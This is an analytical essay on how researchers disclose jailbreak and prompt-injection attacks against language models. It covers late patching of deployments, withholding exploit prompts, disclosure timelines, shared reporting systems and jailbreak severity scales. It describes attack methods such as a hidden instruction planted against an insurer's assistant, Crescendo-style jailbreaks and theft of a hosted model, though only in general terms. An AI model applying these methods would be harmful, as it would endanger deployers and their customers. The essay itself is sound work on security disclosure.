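The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. Adding up the reviews' totals, which counts papers cited in several reviews more than once, gives a ratio of 1.40. Without one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defences, it falls to 1.10. Without another on certified robustness, a kind of defence with mathematical guarantees, it rises to 1.92. The count is therefore better evidence about particular topics than about the whole field.

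Zhang's explanation for the imbalance is persuasive. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. A researcher can also demonstrate an attack in a university laboratory, but a company usually has to build the defence into a product and maintain it.

Zhang doesn't want researchers to publish fewer attacks. Zhang also considers the objection that the field has enough defences but too few people turning them into protection that organisations can use. If so, another defence paper would help the insurer no more than another attack paper would. The Android study supports this objection, since most phones in it lacked fixes that already existed. Zhang accepts that adoption is part of the problem but argues that defences kept inside companies don't add to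 shared knowledge of what works.

Publication also puts pressure on developers. Economic research on disclosure suggests that vendors release patches sooner when they face a deadline, which also benefits late deployers if they eventually install the patch. Publishing the details after a fix is released can't speed up that fix, but researchers who never carried out their threats to publish would soon lose their influence over vendors.

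### How many deployments are late, and what they miss

Perhaps most people use AI through a few large hosts, which can add a filter for all their users at once. If so, the deployments that get fixed late might be too few to affect the decision to publish. Nobody seems to have published a current estimate of how AI use is split between hosted models and private copies. The figures for open Ollama servers and Hugging Face downloads don't measure this split.

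Even a good estimate of usage wouldn't settle the question, because hosts could handle 95% of requests while the remaining 5% included hospitals' patient records and companies' contracts. Hosted applications pinned to an old snapshot can also miss a fix. The objection is strongest when the host can stop the attack with a filter and applies that filter to every snapshot it still offers.

A second difficulty is that many fixes for AI models only partly work, so a deployment that updates late loses less protection. In the previous section's example of a partial fix, late updating accounted for only 226 of the 1,026 attacks that publication added.

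This weakens the argument from late patching, but it isn't a reason to publish. Preventing the other 800 attacks requires a better fix, or for the researcher to stay silent until one exists. Waiting for deployers to install the current fix achieves little. For a bug in serving software, where the fix is complete, late installation accounts for nearly all the harm after the fix is released.

Late patching is a much better reason for caution about attacks that harm deployers or their customers than about attacks that help someone misuse a downloaded model, since that person could remove the model's refusals anyway. Even for attacks on deployers, the publicly recorded cases so far involve flaws in the surrounding software, such as Langflow, and not prompt injections against old models.

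### Would silence protect people?

Withholding an attack makes late-patched deployments safer only if attackers don't learn of it some other way and operators would have done little with the information. Both conditions often fail.

When a developer fixes a flaw without announcing it, operators have no particular reason to install the fix, as with Ollama's memory flaw, CVE-2026-7482. The same is true when a developer trains a model to resist a new prompt injection but mentions only "improved safety." An insurer using the model sees another optional upgrade that might break its application.

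Some operators who ignore updates will ignore warnings too, and publication then harms their customers without helping them. Others would act if they knew, and some tools propose updates automatically once a flaw enters the public vulnerability lists. Jailbreaks and prompt injections rarely enter those lists, so operators have to find out from papers and the news. The break-even point in the earlier example, a 1.8-fold rise in attacks, depends on the assumption that publication halves both the updating time and the share of operators who never update.

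Attacks are also hard to keep secret. Lent and colleagues note that most computer security researchers reject security through obscurity, partly because it gives defenders a false sense of safety. Each additional person a researcher warns privately makes a leak more likely, but warning very few people leaves out the deployers who most need the warning.

A private warning about an attack on a model could leave out small deployers. Smaller banks had a similar problem with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for the cybersecurity partners who could use its Mythos model, although the flaws in that case were in ordinary software. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and smaller banks depended on such partners for news of flaws that Mythos found in software they shared. JPMorganChase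 could not formally pass the findings on until Anthropic changed its confidentiality terms.

Some deployments will never get a fix. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by Kohno and co-authors in which researchers discover a serious vulnerability in a medical device implanted in many patients, but the manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can repair the device. Publishing would let patients make an informed choice about their own bodies, while withholding the finding would preserve their peace of mind. Kohno and co-authors show that different moral theories support different answers about whether to publish.

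An abandoned AI model is an easier case, because its operator can switch it off or cut off its access to other systems. Lent and colleagues say that one language model is usually fairly easy to replace with another. That is optimistic for a company that has to retest a whole application, but the company still has more options than the patient. Its customers may have fewer options, because they often don't know which model reads their claims, so a warning helps them only if the company acts on it.

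Late patching gives researchers a reason to delay publishing a working attack, but much less reason to hide the weakness itself, because operators who can't get a fix most need to know about it.

### What authors of attack papers do

Researchers who attack language models rarely report coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor before publishing. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics at all. By comparison, *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 papers on ordinary computer security, or 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities.

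The comparison is rough. Many papers in both groups had no vendor to warn, and some authors may have warned a vendor without saying so. Many of the language papers attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older ones such as Google's BERT. Lent and colleagues also left out papers that hadn't gone through peer review, although much research on attacks is published without it.

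*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found similar gaps in a related field, research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of the 54 papers it reviewed, 68% included ethics statements, but 43% didn't specify whether other people could obtain the prototype. Readers of those papers can't tell whether the researchers withheld it on purpose.

Recent papers that discuss disclosure make very different choices. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its researchers told OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic about their findings on 21 January 2026. The disclosure process was still under way when they submitted the paper, which appeared in June. They nevertheless released a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others could check and reproduce their work.

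*ADVERSA* (2026) withheld the prompts that had worked and offered them to researchers on request, but did not notify any vendor before publication. The paper explains that the general techniques, such as presenting a request as academic work, were already well known, so there was no new technical flaw to report.

Lent and colleagues praise a 2024 paper by Carlini and co-authors, who found a way to steal part of a hosted language model. Carlini's team told OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk. This approach suited an attack on a hosted model, because OpenAI could change the service for everyone. It would be a poor guide for an attack on downloaded models, where most copies can stay unchanged even if the developer responds within weeks.

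### Publishing a weakness without a working attack

Researchers can publish only part of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between general insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools, each of which helps different people. Ready-made code mostly helps people with little skill, so a researcher might describe a weakness but withhold the text that exploits it.

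Describing an attack while withholding its exact text works better for some attacks than others. It helps when the attack is a long string found by computer search, because finding the string is the difficult part. Withholding a researcher's exact Crescendo prompts does very little, because anyone who understands the idea can write their own. The description also has to be specific enough to teach deployers something, since most of them already know that prompt injection exists.

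Lent and colleagues are wary of withholding code, arguing that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack, while busy defenders need code they can run. Of the 80 papers they examined, 36% had no usable public code. They recommend releasing a demonstration where appropriate, and otherwise explaining the decision to withhold it.

Withholding the working text can hurt deployers such as the insurer, which needs to test whether the hidden instruction still works before it switches to a new model. A general description may not be enough for that test. A researcher could give the text to deployers who prove who they are, as *ADVERSA* does for researchers. But a small company may not know that the offer exists, and most academics don't have time to check every applicant. A large host could run the test itself and tell customers which of its snapshots fail, without giving anyone the text.

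Ways of reducing the harm are easier to publish than attacks. For example, advice to require a separate check before an assistant changes an account's email address protects a deployment and reveals little to an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those first, but they also warn that attackers can learn from some defences. When the Grover team used a detector to screen out its model's fake articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Advice that limits what a model can do is therefore safer to publish than a filter that attackers can test their prompts against.

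### When to publish

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. That period gives a vendor time to write a fix, but it doesn't depend on how many deployers have installed one.

A researcher could instead wait until a certain share of deployments has the fix. In the invented example, 3,000 deployments ran their own copies. A fifth of them would never update, and among the rest, the number still unpatched halved every six months. A researcher who waited for half of the 3,000 to update would publish about eight and a half months after the fix, and one who waited for 70% would publish after 18 months. With a target of 80% or more, the researcher would never publish.

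A rule that delays publication until most deployers have installed the fix also needs a final date, after which the researcher can publish regardless. Otherwise, deployers who ignore every update could keep the attack secret forever. A developer might also benefit from slow updating, since it would postpone embarrassing news. A final date keeps some pressure on the developer, and the researcher can still publish sooner if most deployers update quickly.

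Someone also has to measure uptake of the fix. A host can see which snapshots its customers call, so it could tell a researcher when traffic to the vulnerable ones has fallen far enough. The retirement of the last vulnerable snapshot would be a natural final date for withholding the attack, but at OpenAI it might be two or three years away. For private copies, the researcher could at best use rough signs such as the software versions on open Ollama servers, which don't show which weights an operator has modified. A filter that covers all of a host's snapshots can remove the need to wait for that host's customers to switch, but not the need to wait for private copies to be fixed.

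### Telling several developers and the makers of copies

One attack can work on many companies' models, and the person who finds it usually has to tell each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Reporting forms also differ, from 7 fields for one of OpenAI's to 53 for MITRE's. Some researchers who can't find the right channel post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

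They propose a single form, with six required fields, that produces a machine-readable report. The reporter can send it to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once. When the report names a model, the system adds the relevant developers and coordinators as recipients. Following work by Longpre and co-authors in 2025, the form accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not somebody could exploit it deliberately. The reporter can also download the report without sending it to anyone.

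This could help each developer start on a fix sooner, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it does. Their evidence comes mostly from experts who tried early versions and pointed out confusing terms or missing options. They also warn that collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason the system doesn't store reports by default.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version of a model and whether the reporter used it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the reporter to add these details. Without them, a developer could fix the newest version and never check whether the attack also works on the old snapshot that the insurer uses.

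Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning. For open models that nobody maintains, Lent and colleagues suggest posting a notice where the model is shared, for example on GitHub or Hugging Face, or emailing its makers. They admit that careful private disclosure takes personal contact and doesn't scale.

Warning the makers of every derivative before publication is unrealistic for a popular model. The largest family on Hugging Face has more than 32,000 members, and warning all of their makers would effectively make the attack public. Many derivatives also don't say which model they came from. A researcher could more sensibly warn the upstream developer, the companies that host fine-tuned models for customers, and the makers of the most-downloaded derivatives. Other makers would learn of the weakness at publication, preferably with advice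 on what to do without a fix.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A common measure of severity could help researchers and developers decide how long to withhold an attack. Anthropic proposed one for cybersecurity jailbreaks after the suspension of Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the incident showed there was no consistent way to assess jailbreaks, and that the company was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

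Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
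| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill in using AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A lot | Very little |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic may then raise the level for other reasons, but may not lower it.

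Publishing an attack raises its score, because a technique that a researcher reports confidentially scores 0 for discoverability and gets full marks once it is public. The scale reflects the claim that publication makes an attack easier to use, but it doesn't count anything that defenders learn.

None of the four axes measures how many deployments a fix has reached. Anthropic comes closest when it lists, among its reasons for raising a level, that no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to patch. That reason is about how hard a fix is to make, so it would no longer apply once Anthropic had a working classifier, even if another developer's users were still running unprotected copies of a model with the same weakness.

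Capability gain also depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have been serious, because the draft assumes that no other tool could find it. Today the gain would be zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for misuse, because an old model helps criminals less as better tools become available. But newer models' improvement at hacking doesn't make the insurer's customers any safer from a hidden instruction.

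The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published a similar scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, version 1.0 scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

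The attack on the insurer's assistant would not rate as serious on either scale. The fraudster gets no new ability to break into computers, and Anthropic's draft puts ordinary fraud outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle such cases through their usual policies and security ratings. A developer that used only a jailbreak score to decide which attacks need a long embargo would not give this attack one, although late patching puts the insurer's customers at more risk than most.
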